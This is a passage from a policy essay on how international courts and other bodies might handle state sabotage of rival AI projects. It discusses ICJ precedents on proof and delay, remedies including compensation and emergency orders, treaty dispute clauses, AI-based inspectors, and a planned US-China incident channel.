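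Proving that the AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would be hardest. In the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice refused to treat a witness's opinion about what had probably happened as proof. Court-appointed scientists can give opinions, but here they would have to predict the behaviour of an unfinished system that might no longer exist. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state can expect sabotage if even one rival believes the state's project is too dangerous, but a court would ask whether that belief was justified.

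The closest precedent is a dispute over a dam project that Hungary and Czechoslovakia were building together on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. It pleaded necessity, which can excuse an illegal act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but it found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain. A state relying on forecasts about AI would struggle to meet that standard. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so the plea would be more useful to a state that had corrupted a facility's data than to one that had bombed the facility.

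### How long the ruling would take

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Computing power has probably grown faster than spending, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money. The table shows how much annual spending would grow during a case if it kept doubling.

| Decision | Time from filing | Spending by then |
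|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against Russia, 2022 | 18 days | 3 per cent higher |
| Emergency order for Nicaragua, 1984 | 31 days | 6 per cent higher |
| *Corfu Channel*, liability, 1949 | Nearly 23 months | 3.7 times as high |
| *Nicaragua*, merits, 1986 | Over 26 months | 4.6 times as high |
| *Oil Platforms*, 2003 | 11 years | About 2,000 times as high |

The last figure is only an extrapolation, since no industry can double its spending forever. But even the Nicaragua case, which was fairly quick for a case about armed force, took longer than a leading AI model usually stays ahead of its competitors. A court could issue an emergency order while a training run was still going, but the destroyed project would probably be obsolete by the time of a final judgment.

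Delay in court matters most to a host state that wants to regain its place in the AI race. It matters less for establishing who was responsible, and can even help, because officials may talk after they retire.

### What the judges could order

A declaration is the simplest remedy. Albania got one for the British minesweeping, and the International Court of Justice held that this was sufficient satisfaction, since Albania had not asked for money on that point. After a public strike, a declaration would add little to the known facts, though it would settle whether the strike was legal. After covert sabotage it could be worth much more, because the attacker would have denied involvement. It would also give the host state a firmer basis for countermeasures.

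An order to stop only helps if the unlawful conduct is continuing. The International Court of Justice could order the United States in 1986 to stop supporting the contras because the war was still going on. A single air strike would already be over, but after cyber sabotage the attacker's code could still be hidden in other data centres, and judges could order the attacker to identify and remove it. This would be a new kind of order for the court, and the host state would have trouble checking that the attacker had obeyed it.

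Compensation should in principle put the victim where it would have been without the attack. Buildings and chips have market prices. Developers save copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals, so the value of a lost training run depends largely on whether a copy survived. Suppose a run costs $1 billion over 100 days, an attack stops it on day 60, and a copy from day 55 survives elsewhere. The developer has lost about $50 million of computing. But if replacing the chips takes a year, the host state may feel that its real loss is the year of delay. Silent sabotage makes the loss harder to calculate, because the saved copies may also be corrupt.

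Judges would be unlikely to award compensation for a lost lead over a rival. In 2022, more than 22 years after Congo sued Uganda over its invasion, the ICJ awarded Congo $325 million of the more than $11 billion it had claimed. The court rejected the claim for damage to the economy as a whole because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link to Uganda's conduct. Uganda began paying the same year. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947, almost all it had asked for, but Albania, which like Uganda was not a great power, settled the debt for $2 million in 1992.

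An emergency order would probably be the most useful remedy after a first strike, because it could come while there is still something to protect. The court could order the attacker to leave the remaining sites and repair crews alone, and order both sides to preserve their records, as it ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence in 2020. But states have a poor record of obeying such orders during wars.

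### Asking for an order before a strike

A threatened state can ask for an emergency order before any damage occurs. In October 2023 Guyana asked the ICJ to restrain Venezuela, which claims about two-thirds of Guyana's territory and was preparing a referendum on making that area a Venezuelan state. The judges took Venezuelan officials' statements as evidence of a real risk. On 1 December they unanimously ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in the disputed area, which Guyana controls. Venezuela held the referendum two days later. It did not invade, but it may never have intended to.

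In 1992, the United States and Britain were demanding that Libya hand over two men accused of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya sued both countries under the Montreal Convention and asked the International Court of Justice to forbid them from coercing it. Days after the hearing, the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya, and the judges refused the order by eleven votes to five because the Council's decision took priority over the treaty. A permanent member could use this defence only if none of the other four vetoed the resolution.

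A government that publicly set a rival a deadline to shut down a named data centre would be in much the same position as Venezuela. The threatened state might well get an order if a treaty already gave the court jurisdiction. Secret sabotage usually gives no warning, and a general policy of sabotaging dangerous AI projects would probably be too vague to show urgency. In 1991 the judges refused Finland's request to halt a Danish bridge because it would not block any ships until years later.

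The threatened state would also have to show that money could not repair the harm. This is hard to show for buildings and chips, so the state would do better to point to harm to people living nearby or to hospitals that depend on the servers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large AI data centres far from cities. That would save lives in an attack but weaken the legal case for preventing one.

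The state that sued would also have to reveal what it was building, and the attacker could ask the judges to make it pause. The judges can direct orders at both sides, so a government that went to court to protect a training run might win a promise of safety but also be ordered to stop training.

### Alternatives to a court

A future AI treaty could include rules for AI facilities and its own dispute clause. A state whose data centre was bombed could then sue under those rules instead of fitting its claim into a treaty about trade or aviation. The drafters could set short deadlines and let neutral experts examine secret evidence without showing it to the opposing government. They could also keep the clause in force for some years after a state left the treaty, so withdrawing to avoid lawsuits, as the United States has done with other treaties, would be less useful.

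But governments would still have to agree to the clause, and they could disobey a ruling. Arms control treaties suggest they would probably avoid judges. In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia gave compliance questions to a joint commission of their own officials. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute to the ICJ only by mutual consent.

A technical body could establish facts faster than judges and with more expertise. The ICJ considered sending its own investigators in the Nicaragua case but decided against it, partly because they might have had to visit the United States, which was boycotting the case. The closest model is the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify the attackers. After it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate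 in November 2017. The following June the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to let the organisation name those responsible, and no state could veto the decision. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, but they cannot order anyone to pay or stop.

For AI sites, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. Such a system would examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, so the owner would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials. A court could use these reports to establish what the machines were doing, which would be the hardest question for it to answer. But the host state would have to admit the inspectors before an attack, since afterwards there may be nothing left to inspect, and both governments would have to trust the system.

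Governments have so far agreed only on more modest steps. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue between the United States and China and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. The Chinese government confirmed the plan the next day but used the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders did not sign a formal agreement on AI. In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, which is meant to cover serious incidents involving each country's models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). That description fits an AI accident better than an attack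 on a data centre, though officials could presumably use the channel for both.

A call over the channel needs no jurisdiction and takes minutes, and officials can discuss intelligence without publishing it. If a training run failed for unknown reasons, one government could use the channel to question the other before retaliating for what might have been a software fault. But no neutral party would check the answer, and a saboteur could lie. A government can also refuse a call, just as it can refuse to appear in court. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also connects only two countries, so the UAE and Bahrain, whose data centres Iran has bombed, could not use it.
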